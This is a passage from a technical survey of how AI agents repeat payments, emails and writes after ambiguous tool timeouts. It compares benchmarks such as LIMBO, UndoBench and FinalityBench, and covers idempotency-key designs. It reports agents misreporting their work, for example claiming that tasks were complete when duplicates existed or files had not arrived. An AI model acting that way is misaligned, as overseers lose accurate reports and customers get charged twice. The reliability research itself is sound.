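Ordinary requests rarely say that each action must happen exactly once, so Li reran part of the experiment on six models without that instruction. For faults that an agent could resolve by reading back the state, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. Weaker models accounted for most of the increase, rising from 29% to 51%, while frontier models rose from 4% to 7%. The rate rose from 58% to 71% under late commits and barely changed under redelivery. The main results may therefore understate how often agents duplicate actions under ordinary instructions, especially agents built on cheaper models.

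When Li removed the statements about delayed read-backs from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent did not help (24% duplicates). Five sentences of general advice about timeouts raised MAI-Code 1.1 Flash's exactly-once success from 59% to 67%, but made little difference to the two strongest models in that test. Asking for reflection on the error before continuing did not improve any of the four models.

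Li found no sign that agents take more care with actions they cannot undo, such as sending an email, than with those they can, such as making a refundable charge. After an ambiguous fault, agents repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%. The 90% interval for the irreversible rate minus the reversible rate is −1.6 to 8.5 percentage points, which is too wide to conclude either that agents are more careless with irreversible actions or that they treat both alike.

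### Reports that miss the duplicate

The main experiment produced 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate. In 90% of them, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also did not list any operation as uncertain. A manager reading the report on a renewal would see that the agent had sent the receipt and have no reason to look for a second one.

Most of these agents had no evidence of the duplicate when they acted. Li's episode counts and rates imply that about 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redelivery. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 checked LinkedIn before repeating a post, but the original post appeared after the retry. Its report was wrong, but the agent was not hiding a duplicate it knew about. It did know that the first attempt had timed out, so it could have listed the post as uncertain. After a redelivery, it would not have had a timeout to report.

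*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examines false claims of success more broadly. These claims made up 45–48% of failures on airline and retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the customer also operates some of the controls. These percentages are not comparable with Li's 90%, which covers only episodes with a duplicate. The paper also tested whether other language models could spot the false claims by reading the record of a run. None of the five judges scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, partly because confident closing words swayed them. Asking a second model to review the agent's report is therefore a weaker safeguard than checking the payment service's own records.

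### How other experiments compare

LIMBO's paired worlds follow a design from Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), a Research Square preprint. Sun built 81 software-engineering templates in which the same timeout appears whether or not the action was completed. Li reports that the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key.

Differences in setup explain part of the gap between Sun's one half and LIMBO's 0.5%. Sun's figure applies to agents without a status query or stable key, whereas most LIMBO services let the agent check what happened, and LIMBO's agents are asked for exactly-once behaviour. Both experiments suggest that agents recover much better when the tool lets them find out what happened. Sun excluded delayed read-backs and partial effects, so the study provides little evidence about the faults that LIMBO's frontier models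 most often failed to handle.

IdempotencyBench (2026), by Gopnal Swamy, also grades against a hidden ledger, but its reported results come from scripted agents, which follow fixed rules. These agents can be used to test what a retry rule does to a service, but not how often a language model would choose that rule. Swamy argues that exactly-once behaviour depends on the system that executes the calls, not on prompting. LIMBO's results support this for late commits and redelivery, but are evidence against it for lost acknowledgements, where both the choice of model and a single sentence in the instructions changed the results.

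After a timeout and an empty read-back, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 of Liu and colleagues' trials, but in Li's LIMBO tests the same model created a duplicate in 65% of late-commit episodes. Liu and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning and allowed it only one decision, while Li's agents had up to 40 tool calls to finish the job. An agent that declines to retry at first may still retry a few steps later.

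Other models retried more often in the single-decision test. GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 177 of 192 trials when no key was available, although the prompt labelled the evidence as weak. Terra retried 17 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first.

Agents can also err by failing to retry. Retinraj ran 3,456 episodes, including 576 that used the original task wording and in which the first write had never happened. Agents recovered properly in only 39 of those 576. When the instructions defined the required effect and described how to recover, agents recovered properly in 576 of 576. In further tests, agents given only the definition made valid recoveries in 276 of 288 cases, and those given only the recovery steps did so in all 288. LIMBO's agents completed 99% of comparable tasks under Li's wording, so a low duplicate rate may partly reflect instructions that discourage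 agents from trying again.

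## Checking whether an action happened before repeating it

When an agent can't tell whether an action took effect, it can check before trying again, a strategy known as verify-before-retry. The model can decide to check, or the harness can do it without involving the model. This works well when the original request has finished and the service shows its effects promptly. It fails if the request is still in flight, unless the agent knows how long that can last.

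### From a timeout to a decision

Suppose the $1,200 charge times out at noon. Verify-before-retry then takes five steps:

1. The harness sorts the response. A clear success or a clear refusal needs no further check, but a timeout or an HTTP 500 does.
2. The harness waits, which gives the service time to finish the request and update the data it uses to answer queries.
3. It asks the payment service for a charge that carries this renewal's invoice number. This only reads data, so the harness can safely do it many times.
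4. It turns the answer into one of three verdicts: the charge happened, it did not happen, or the outcome is unknown.
5. If the charge happened, the agent moves on to the licence. If it did not, the harness sends the charge again. If the outcome is unknown, the harness checks again later or asks a person.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper around tool calls that follows most of this procedure. After an "unknown" verdict, it waits and checks again until it runs out of attempts, then returns "failure". Their experiment allowed only one retry, so a single unknown verdict ended the process. Labelling an unknown result "failure" is risky, because someone who reads "charge failed" may well charge the card by hand.

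In step 4, an empty search result means "did not happen" only if the original request can no longer take effect and any effect has had time to show up in the search. Until both are true, the right verdict is "unknown".

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a payment system with a status query that makes this distinction. In one case, a shop submits a card payment at second 10 and the payment settles at second 300. An agent takes over at second 120 and has until second 600 to ship the goods. At second 121, a copy of the payment processor's records lists the payment as submitted, and the authoritative status query returns "unknown" because the payment has no outcome yet. If the agent submits a new payment under a new reference, the customer pays twice. If it waits and queries again after second 300, it learns that the payment has settled and can still ship on time.

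### What the check has to look for

A check needs a precise statement of what should be true afterwards, known as a postcondition. For an invoice entry, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use

*C*(*S′*) = (the row exists) ∧ (its invoice number matches) ∧ (its amount matches),

where *S′* is the state after the call and ∧ means "and". Suppose the service creates the row for the renewal's invoice, fills in the number and crashes before it writes the amount. A check that looks only for a row with that number passes, and the agent moves on, leaving an invoice for nothing. The full postcondition fails because the amount is missing.

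If the harness resends the whole request after a failed postcondition, it could create a second row, so the right repair here is to fill in the amount. Likewise, after a half-finished batch in LIMBO, the agent should insert only the missing rows. The check therefore has to show which parts exist. A developer has to write it for each kind of action, because a tool call's name and arguments don't reveal everything the action should achieve.

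Agents may also need to check responses that report success. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gave three models false reports in simulated tasks, such as "success" when the requested change had not happened. When the models could check the actual state, their rate of incorrect final claims fell by 27.8 percentage points. The drop was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cautious reports already avoided these errors. In a smaller test of 27 matched pairs, where the response overstated an effect that had only partly happened, checking raised the share of correct claims by 51.9 points.

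Agents also misread the results of their checks. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested seven models on a live data service that spans several storage sites. One task was to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. In 23 of 56 runs without an injected fault, the file had not arrived within the 30-second deadline, yet the agents reported 21 of these as complete. They had made some kind of check in 20 of the 21:

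- In six runs, the agent saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway.
- In five, it took the successful submission of the transfer as proof of arrival.
- In four, it read the total size of the parent directory instead of the size of the file.
- In the other five, the file did arrive, but after the deadline.

The renewal agent could make a similar mistake by searching for "a $1,200 charge to this customer" and finding last year's.

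Orzechowski and colleagues then moved the check into a separate program, which read the file's size at the target site every three seconds and withheld the agent's report until the size was right. If the agent had never made a valid request, the program prompted it to try again. If a valid request was still pending, the program waited, and if the evidence was inconclusive, it checked once more. In 112 runs, half of them with an added transfer delay, the program accepted 109 completions, and later readings contradicted none of them. Only waiting after each failed check would have completed at most 40 of the 56 runs without the delay, because waiting doesn't help when the agent never made a request. For the two models with billing data, the extra work added 5–17% to model costs. The study measured whether tasks finished, not whether agents duplicated anything, but it provides rare evidence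 from a real service.

### Results with one small model

*Verified Tool Calls*, by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, measured duplicates directly. All its agents used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated environment. In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, set it to active and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to update a row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The main comparison had 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, the probabilities were 35% for timeouts, 25% for delayed reads, 15% for partial effects and 10% for conflicts with other changes.

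| Task and fault level | Duplicates: retry at once | Duplicates: check first | Task success: retry at once | Task success: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

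Checking first reduced duplicates in all six settings. The paper's summary calls the reduction significant throughout, but its table gives *p*-values just above the usual 0.05 threshold for the customer task at low and medium fault levels. With 25 runs per cell, these results are weak evidence against the method and mostly reflect the small size of the experiment. At the highest fault level, a fifth of the runs that checked first still duplicated something, and all of those runs counted as successes.

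The comparison probably overstates what the wrapper would add to a capable agent, because the baseline model was instructed to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, while the wrapper checked and sent keys. In LIMBO, Li added a check before each retry to the harness of agents that were already free to check for themselves. Exactly-once success across all tested faults rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, but changed by at most one percentage point for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because these models already checked.

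It is unclear whether the retry is worth having. In a separate test, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared their wrapper with a version that checked but never retried, using only the customer task at the medium fault level. The version without retries succeeded in about 80% of runs and created duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and created duplicates in 28%. The researchers treat the two as comparable. A retry can repair a request that never ran, but the simulator can also inject a fault into the retry.

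### Why no amount of checking settles every timeout

Li's first proposition concerns a write that creates a new effect each time and accepts no idempotency key. Suppose the write times out, and the request either never executes or executes after a further delay δ. Take any policy that acts only on what it observes and always completes the task within a time *T* when the request never executes. According to the proposition, this policy always creates a duplicate when the request does execute late, if δ > *T* + λ, where λ is the lag of the read-back.

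The charge example shows how the proof works. Suppose the charge times out at 12:00 and the payment service's list of charges has no lag. The agent's policy is to check the list at 12:02, 12:05 and 12:09, and to charge again at 12:09 if the charge still isn't listed.

1. In the first world, the network lost the original request. No charge will ever appear, so the agent can complete the task only by charging again, which it does at 12:09.
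2. In the second world, the original request is sitting in a queue and will go through at 12:15. The agent sees the same timeout and the same three empty lists.
3. By 12:09 the agent has exactly the same evidence in both worlds. It therefore charges the card in the second world too.
4. At 12:15 the original request goes through, and the customer has paid $2,400.

If the agent retries at 13:00 instead, the same problem occurs when the request stays in the queue until after 13:00. A more capable model would face the same problem because it would have the same evidence. Choosing at random whether to retry doesn't help either, because an agent that is certain to charge again in the first world is equally certain to do so in the second. Li's condition is stricter than necessary. Any delay longer than *T* is enough, since a lag in the list can only postpone the moment when the two worlds start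 to look different.

The proposition still leaves the agent some options. It can avoid duplicates by never repeating an uncertain charge, but some customers will then go uncharged. It might also be able to cancel the original request, though *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that only some services allow this. Once the service confirms the cancellation, the agent can charge again, but the cancellation request may itself time out. A third option is to reuse an idempotency key, which the next section explains.

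The remaining option requires a known limit on the delay. If every request either takes effect within a time Δ after the timeout or never does, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and check once, where *t*₀ is the time of the timeout and λ is the longest the list can lag. If the timeout is at 12:00, Δ is two minutes and λ is one minute, an empty list at 12:03 proves that the charge did not happen and never will. According to Li, few services document a limit on the delay.

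### How long to wait

Li tested waiting before a repeat on four models, with faults in which every timed-out request was still in flight. When an agent tried to repeat such a request, the harness held the repeat until a chosen time, plus any documented lag in the read-back, had passed since the original request. It then checked for an effect and let the repeat through only if it found none. In one set of episodes, every request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In the other, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours. These delays were heavy-tailed, meaning that very long ones were fairly common. A delay of one to two hours was as likely as one of one to two minutes.

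| Chosen wait | 90-second delay: exactly-once success | 90-second delay: average time | Varying delay: exactly-once success | Varying delay: average time | Varying delays covered by the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left to itself | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min | – |
| None, but check first | 38% | 2.8 min | 36% | 2.8 min | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min | 12% |
| 120 seconds | 99% | 3.8 min | not tested | not tested | – |
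| 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min | 50% |
| 15 minutes | not tested | not tested | 71% | 14.3 min | 62% |
| 1 hour | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min | 82% |

With the 90-second delay, success rises sharply when the wait before checking increases from 60 to 120 seconds. At 60 seconds the request has not yet taken effect, so even a perfect check finds nothing. By 120 seconds the check can find the completed action, and the harness stops the repeat. The longer wait made episodes less than a minute longer on average than leaving the agent to itself, so waiting is a quick remedy if the delay is short and known.

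With the varying delay, even an hour's wait left 16% of episodes with a duplicate. Every repeat sent while the original was still pending caused a duplicate, and the success rate is slightly higher than the share of delays covered by the wait only because some agents never tried to repeat the request. A reference policy that was given the time at which each pending request would take effect reached 99% success in an average of 19.5 minutes. The one-hour rule took two and a half times as long and still did worse, because it made agents wait an hour even when the delay was short, and an hour was not enough for the longest delays. These percentages depend on the distribution that Li chose. Its longest delay is two hours, so waiting slightly longer than that would have covered every case, but a real service may not have a maximum delay.

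Waiting is still necessary even with a better read-back. In another reference condition, the harness could read the true current state of every service without lag, but could not detect requests still in flight. Exactly-once success with the 90-second delay was 54%.

For the renewal, checking is enough if the payment service documents a limit on pending requests, shows new charges within a known time, and lets the agent search by invoice number. The agent must also have time to wait. In Sharma's benchmark, a hand-written rule that took no irreversible step until the payment had a final status handled 85.4% of tasks exactly right, compared with 54.0% for a rule that polled copies of the records. Checking the same copy again before an irreversible step didn't help (53.5%), because no time had passed between the two checks. When the final status arrived after the shipping deadline, the rule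 that waited for it got every case wrong, losing an average of $245 per case under Sharma's assumed costs.

### When a check replaces a safer choice

As the last section described, LIMBO's frontier agents duplicated more writes with a lagging read-back than with none, because they trusted its empty results instead of asking the operator. Late commits do not explain all of these duplicates. For lost acknowledgements where the agent had checked before repeating the write, Li found a duplicate rate of 0.8% with an up-to-date read-back and 13.4% with a lagging one. In these episodes the effect already existed when the agent checked, and waiting out the lag would have revealed it. The tool descriptions stated the lag, so at least some agents had the information they needed and did not use it properly.

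Li also built a stronger wrapper, called the guard, to prevent such mistakes. It checks again after the documented lag and attaches idempotency keys where a service accepts them. If a write cannot be read back, the guard blocks a repeat and tells the agent to escalate. It also adds a note to ambiguous responses telling the model that the outcome is unknown. The table shows duplicate rates for four models under LIMBO's ordinary tool contracts, where most writes accept no key.

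| Fault | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 0% |
| Misleading HTTP 500 | 21% | 0% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% |

The guard eliminated duplicates wherever a read-back could show that the action had taken effect. MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four models, benefited most. Its exactly-once success rate across all tested faults rose from 59% to 76%, while Claude Opus 5.5's stayed at 77%.

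With the guard, GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate under late commits rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's note stated that the guard would check before letting through an identical retry, and GPT-6 Sol relied on that check. The model escalated in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and checked and then retried in 88% instead of 59%. The guard's check was no better than the model's own at detecting requests still in flight, so the extra retries produced extra duplicates.

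Li did not isolate the note as the cause. A later test removed parts of the guard one at a time, but only for the two models the guard helped most. Removing the note left their duplicate rate unchanged. The change in GPT-6 Sol's behaviour still fits the explanation well. Li recommends that a harness either state the uncertainty without promising to resolve it, or attach keys without announcing it.

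### What it costs to ask a person

An escalation takes up somebody's time and delays the task. LIMBO's operator takes 15 simulated minutes to answer. Agents used an average of 0.6 operator minutes per episode without the guard and 0.4 with it, so most episodes needed no help. Without the guard, the duplicate rate was no higher when the operator never answered (26%) than when the operator did (28%). Li reports only duplicates for this test, not how many tasks remained unfinished.

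Whether a question is worth asking depends on the cost of guessing. Repeating an uncertain charge does *pD* harm on average and stopping does (1 − *p*)*O*, where, as before, *p* is the chance that the original has happened or still will, and *D* and *O* are the harms of a double and a missed charge. If a question costs *E* and always gets a correct answer in time, asking is better than either guess when

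*E* < *pD* and *E* < (1 − *p*)*O*.

Sharma assumes that handing a case to an analyst costs $18. If a double charge does $150 of harm and a missed one $50, the agent should repeat the charge when *p*, the probability that the first charge went through, is below 12%, stop when it is above 64%, and ask the analyst in between. The agent can't determine *p* from a timeout alone, but the middle range is so wide that a rough estimate will often be accurate enough. If asking cost $40, it would never be the best choice, whatever the value of *p*.

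The wait for an answer grows when many questions arrive together, as they would during an outage of the payment service. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available in any given period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period, so *n* questions submitted at once take an average of *n*/*a* periods to clear. If a period lasts 15 minutes and the person is available in one period out of four, a single question takes about an hour, but the last of ten takes about ten hours, by which time some of those licences may have lapsed.

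While it is unclear whether a charge went through, other agents may be spending from the same budget. If the renewal agent's $1,200 charge is unresolved and a second agent treats that money as unspent, the two can together exceed the limit even if neither repeats a call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests reserving part of the shared budget for each pending request and updating the reservation once the service reports that the request has completed or been cancelled.

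## How a service recognises a repeated request

Checking whether a request took effect before retrying it doesn't work if the original is still in flight. An idempotency key avoids this problem by marking the original request and its repeats as meant to cause a single effect. In the renewal, K1 is the key for the $1,200 charge.

A service cannot reliably recognise a repeated request by comparing contents alone. Two requests to charge the same customer $1,200 could be one renewal sent twice, or the renewals of two licences with the same price.

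### Handling one key

A service can handle a request with a key roughly like this:

```
handle(caller, key, request):
    try to insert a record: caller, key, hash(request), "running"

    if a record for this caller and key already exists:
        if its hash differs from hash(request): return "key already used"
        if its state is "running":              return "still in progress"
        return its stored response

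    in one database transaction:
        response = carry out the request
        store response in the record and set its state to "done"
    return response
```

When the charge request first arrives with K1, the service inserts the record, charges the card and stores the response. If that response is lost and the harness sends the request again, the service finds the record and returns the stored response.

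The service looks up the key and reserves it in one step by inserting a record. If it did these separately, two copies of the request could arrive together, and the service could find no record for either and charge the card twice. A database can require each combination of caller and key to be unique, so one insertion succeeds and the other fails.

A duplicate request that arrives while the original is still running usually gets an HTTP 409, the code for a conflict. Stripe tells developers to wait and then send the same key and parameters again, because a new key can start a second operation. An agent could make this mistake if it treated the 409 as an ordinary failure and started over.

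The hash lets the service detect when a key is reused with a different request. Suppose the agent reuses K1 but asks for $1,250. If the service returned the old success response, it would wrongly indicate that $1,250 had been charged. If the service carried out the request, the customer would pay twice. Services therefore reject the request. Whop, a platform for selling online, returns an error if the method, path, query, body or API version differs from the original. The same check prevents an agent from rewording a receipt and sending it under the old key. Stripe advises callers to confirm that the original request did not succeed and is not still running before they send a corrected one under a new key.

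The record includes the caller because two callers might choose the same key, such as "charge-1". *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a proposed internet standard, warns that an attacker could guess simple keys and obtain responses meant for other callers. It recommends looking up each key together with something that only the service knows about the caller.

### Crashes between the effect and the record

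If the effect is a row in the service's own database, one transaction can save both the effect and the response. A crash then leaves either both or neither, depending on whether the transaction had committed. Munjal gives the same rule in slides for a developer conference and argues that only the server can enforce idempotency.

A crash may leave the request's record marked "running", so every repeat gets a 409 error. The service needs to release such records, for example after five minutes. But the original worker might only be slow, in which case a repeat starts a second worker on the same charge. To prevent a duplicate, the final transaction should commit only if its worker still holds the reservation on the record.

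A card payment is harder because the service has to call a bank, and its database transaction can't include what the bank does. If the service crashes after the bank has debited the card but before storing the response, it restarts with K1 still marked "running". Like the agent after its timeout, it can't tell whether the payment went through. If the bank uses keys to detect repeated requests, the service can resend the request with the same key it used before the crash. Otherwise, it has to check the payment's status with the bank.

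The same gap appears when a tool combines several services. Suppose the software company builds a "renew" tool that accepts K1, charges the card, extends the licence and calls a mail service that takes no keys. If the tool crashes just after sending the receipt and then runs that step again, the customer gets a second receipt, even though the agent used K1 correctly. Munjal recommends saving the email as a pending job in the same transaction as the main record, so that a crash cannot lose it. The worker that later sends the email can still send it twice if the mail service doesn't recognise repeats.

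### Why it is safe to keep sending the same key

Li's second proposition gives sufficient conditions for keys to produce an exactly-once effect in all five hidden outcomes, including late commits and redelivery. The service has to execute each key at most once, return the original outcome for repeated requests, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. The caller has to keep sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement.

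In the proof, at most one copy of the request takes effect because all copies carry the same key, and at least one does because the caller keeps retrying until it gets an acknowledgement.

In the example of the queued charge, the original request was stuck from 12:00 until 12:15, and the agent sent a second request at 12:09. If both requests carry K1, the service charges the card at 12:09. When the original request leaves the queue at 12:15, the service finds K1 in its records and returns the stored response. The customer pays $1,200 once, and the agent doesn't have to work out why the original request timed out.

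Spelled out for a real service, the proposition needs several things to hold:

- Every copy carries K1, including the original.
- The service never carries out K1 twice, even if copies arrive together or the service crashes.
- It remembers K1 for as long as another copy might arrive.
- If the work stops partway, a repeat finishes the missing part.
- The caller keeps sending, and the service eventually confirms success.

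Li tested this by giving every non-idempotent write in LIMBO an optional key. The table shows duplicate rates for four models. For the last column, the harness also used the guard from the previous section, which attaches keys automatically.

| Fault | Few writes accept keys | All writes accept keys | All accept keys, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading HTTP 500 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
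| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The remaining late-commit duplicates occurred where assumptions did not hold. In 432 cases, agents repeated a pending write with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the original write had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate.

Keys were also much faster than waiting. With LIMBO's varying delays of up to two hours, keys and the guard together reached 94% exactly-once success in an average of 1.5 simulated minutes, while the one-hour wait reached 84% in 50 minutes. Without keys on every write, even a reference policy that could see requests in flight reached only 87% across the tested faults, because a caller can't stop the transport from delivering a request twice.

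LIMBO's simulated services keep these promises perfectly, whereas real ones attach conditions.

### What real services promise

Stripe runs two versions of its API, with different rules for repeated requests. *Idempotent requests* covers the older version, v1, and *API v2 overview* covers the newer one. The work-management platform monday.com sets out its rules in *Idempotency*.

| Service | Requests that accept a key | How long the service keeps it | What a repeat does if the original failed |
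|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe v1 | All POST requests | At least 24 hours | Returns the stored error, if execution had begun |
| Stripe v2 | All POST and DELETE requests | 30 days | Runs the failed work again |
| monday.com | Changes sent by POST | 30 minutes | Runs again, unless the error came in a response with a success code |

These rules matter most after an HTTP 500, which Stripe v1 stores and returns to every repeat. The customer can't pay twice under K1, but if the charge failed, repeating the request won't complete it. Stripe may later repair the operation, but the stored response stays the same. Developers therefore have to look up the charge or wait for a notification from Stripe. Stripe recommends attaching a local identifier, such as the renewal's invoice number, so they can match the charge to their own records.

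On monday.com, any response outside the success range frees the key, and the next request with it runs as new. This lets a repeat complete work that really failed. But if the service created an item and then returned a 500, the repeat would create a second one. The documentation recommends using a key when retrying after server errors, but the key prevents a duplicate in that case only if the service had stored a success or the failed attempt had no effect.

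Stripe v2 comes closest to Li's assumptions. If the original request succeeded, the service makes no new changes on a retry. If it failed or partly failed, the service runs the failed work again without repeating side effects. When the service can no longer complete the request, it returns an error that explains why, so Li's caller would not get an exactly-once success.

monday.com also handles some errors in the opposite way. It uses GraphQL, a query language in which a response can carry the success code 200 and still list errors. The service stores such a response and returns it for the full 30 minutes. If the agent asked for two changes and only one worked, sending the same key again won't complete the other, and sending both changes under a new key could duplicate the one that worked.

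Other limits can remove the protection even when the caller makes no mistake. monday.com does not store a response that is empty, is larger than 1 MB, or exceeds the storage limit for that combination of user and app. A repeated request then runs again, even if it arrives seconds later.

The time limit is a particular problem for agents, which may pause for approval or restart after a crash. Suppose an agent creates a task on monday.com, loses the response and resumes 45 minutes later. It retries with the original key, but the service no longer has that key on record and creates a second task. Stripe tells v1 callers who still don't know the outcome after 24 hours to stop retrying and investigate before using either the old key or a new one. A harness therefore needs to record when it sent the original request as well as which key it used.

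Services also differ in which requests accept a key, where the key goes and what it is called. Shopify's *Idempotent requests* lists card payments and subscription billing attempts among the requests that accept keys. PayPal takes the key in a header called PayPal-Request-Id, while Square takes it in the body of the request. AWS calls it a client token in many of its services. A harness needs to know each service's rules to attach keys correctly.

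The draft by Jena and colleagues would standardise the header's name and some of the errors. A service should return 400 if a required key is missing, 409 if the original request is still running and 422 if the request has changed. The service would have to publish its rules, including any expiry, but could choose how long to keep a key. The draft belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The version of 22 October 2026 is a work in progress and expires on 25 April 2027.

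The working group is still discussing what a service should return when a client repeats a request that failed. In the previous version of the draft, Jena and Dalal (2025) said the service should return the result of the earlier operation, whether a success or an error, as Stripe v1 does. Under the new wording, the response should be consistent with completing the request as the user intended. This seems to allow the service to run failed work again, as Stripe v2 does.

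### When the agent sends keys and most services ignore them

A client can attach a key to any request, but Jena and colleagues point out that it can't assume the service will respect the key. UndoBench, by Sah and colleagues, shows how much this matters. They built 36 workflows across eight areas and used 12 in their main experiment. In each trial, an agent did the same task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgement. Comparing the two runs shows whether an agent failed to recover or couldn't do the task in the first place.

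Over 2,880 pairs of runs, the main experiment compared simple retrying, retrying with keys, and a journal kept by the harness. It used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which were already old and small by 2026. The agents completed 84% of tasks without a fault and recovered in 47% of those cases when the acknowledgement was lost. Results were almost the same whether the agent called tools directly or through LangGraph.

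Simple retrying produced duplicates in 53% of trials, and retrying with keys in 45%. The journal produced duplicates in 52%, because it could not query the services to check whether a change had happened.

Keys made so little difference because only three of the twelve workflows used services that honoured them. Another three workflows prevented duplicates by other means. In the remaining six, the services ignored the keys, and repeated requests caused duplicates in 436 of 480 trials. The entire improvement, 76 fewer trials with duplicates, came from two payment workflows. Duplicates fell from 60% to zero in a subscription renewal much like the example here, and from 35% to zero in an international transfer.

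Keys raised the recovery rate by an average of 10.7 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 24), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The average mostly reflects how many services honour keys, so it is a poor measure of how well keys work on a service that honours them.

Sah and colleagues then made all twelve services able to recognise keys. They ran this test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, so its result is comparable with those models' earlier runs, not with the 45% from the Llama study.

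| Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, lost acknowledgement | Trials with a duplicate | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple retrying | 58% | 21% |
| Keys, honoured by three services | 48% | 33% |
| Keys, honoured by all twelve | 0% (0 of 960) | 97% |

The same models went from duplicating effects in almost half of trials to duplicating none. Of the 21 failures to recover, 17 happened before the agent had called any tool. The simulated services kept their keys in memory during each run, and the experiment never restarted them, so it did not test what happens when a service crashes after carrying out a request but before recording it.

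Keys did not help when the fault occurred partway through a change. The next table covers the four workflows in which Sah and colleagues could test all three points, again with Gemini and GLM. After planning the main study, they added the method that checks first.

| Method | Recovered: fault before the change | Recovered: fault during it | Recovered: acknowledgement lost | Duplicates: fault during it |
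|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | 77% | 0% | 43% | 83% |
| Retry with keys | 77% | 0% | 46% | 82% |
| Check first | 77% | 26% | 75% | 54% |

When a change stopped partway, checking first led to recovery only in the cloud workflow, where the agent could see that a new version of the service already existed and continue from there. In the other three workflows, the agent either could not see the unfinished part or could not repair it.

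Sah and colleagues conclude that a key for each call cannot restore a change made of several steps, but their experiment is weak evidence against keys because none of these four workflows used a service that supported them. In LIMBO, a repeated key made the service resume an unfinished batch, and duplicates from partial batches fell from 25% to zero. A key can therefore help with a partial change if the service records its progress. It does not help if the service stores only complete responses, or if the unfinished work spans several requests.

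### Rules that reject a second effect

A service can also prevent duplicates without storing keys and responses. With a uniqueness constraint, the database rejects a second row with the same value in a chosen field. If the payment service allows only one charge per invoice number, it can reject a repeat even when the agent sends a new key or none at all. In UndoBench, such a constraint blocked a second database migration, and Git rejected a release tag that already existed.

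The constraint must match what the business allows. A rule of one charge per customer per day would also stop a customer from renewing a second licence that day. A repeated request also gets an error instead of the original success, so the agent has to recognise that "already exists" may mean its earlier attempt worked. With simple retrying, the Llama agents recovered from a lost acknowledgement in only 52% of the migration trials they could complete without a fault. Sah and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but agents misreading a rejected repeat as a failure would have this effect.

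A conditional write suits changes to existing data. The agent reads the record and its version number, then asks the service to change the record only if the version is still the same. Suppose an account is at version 7 when the agent sets it to active, and the response gets lost. That change moves the account to version 8. An employee then suspends the account, which moves it to version 9. If the agent repeats "set to active if the version is 7", the service rejects the request and the account stays suspended. An idempotency key would also protect the suspension, but only until the service deleted the key.

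Conditional writes can't prevent an ordinary email from being sent twice, because the mail service has no existing record whose version it could compare. A key or a uniqueness rule can, if the mail service offers one.

### What agent protocols provide

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools and calling them on outside servers. Since March 2025, servers have been able to mark a tool as idempotent with a field called `idempotentHint`. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that the field is false by default and that clients must not trust it unless they trust the server. A harness can use the hint to judge that a tool is probably safe to repeat, but the hint does not make the tool safe to repeat, and it gives the harness no way to mark two calls as attempts at the same charge.

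In *wip*, the developer MarlzRana (2026) proposed adding an `idempotencyKey` field to tool calls, so that a client could retry after a timeout with the same key. The proposal closed without becoming part of the Model Context Protocol. The project's list of active proposals on tool annotations contains four drafts, on subjects such as checks before a call and markings for sensitive data. None has a key field as its stated subject.

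The July 2026 revision makes it more important for servers to recognise repeats. According to TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, a tool can now pause partway through an action to request more input, and the client resumes it by sending the call again. If the tool charged a card before pausing, its developer must ensure the repeated call does not charge it again. TinyFish quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

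Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the same revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to connect several calls now issues an identifier, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. That identifier can show that two calls concern the same renewal, but not whether the second call retries the same charge or requests another one.

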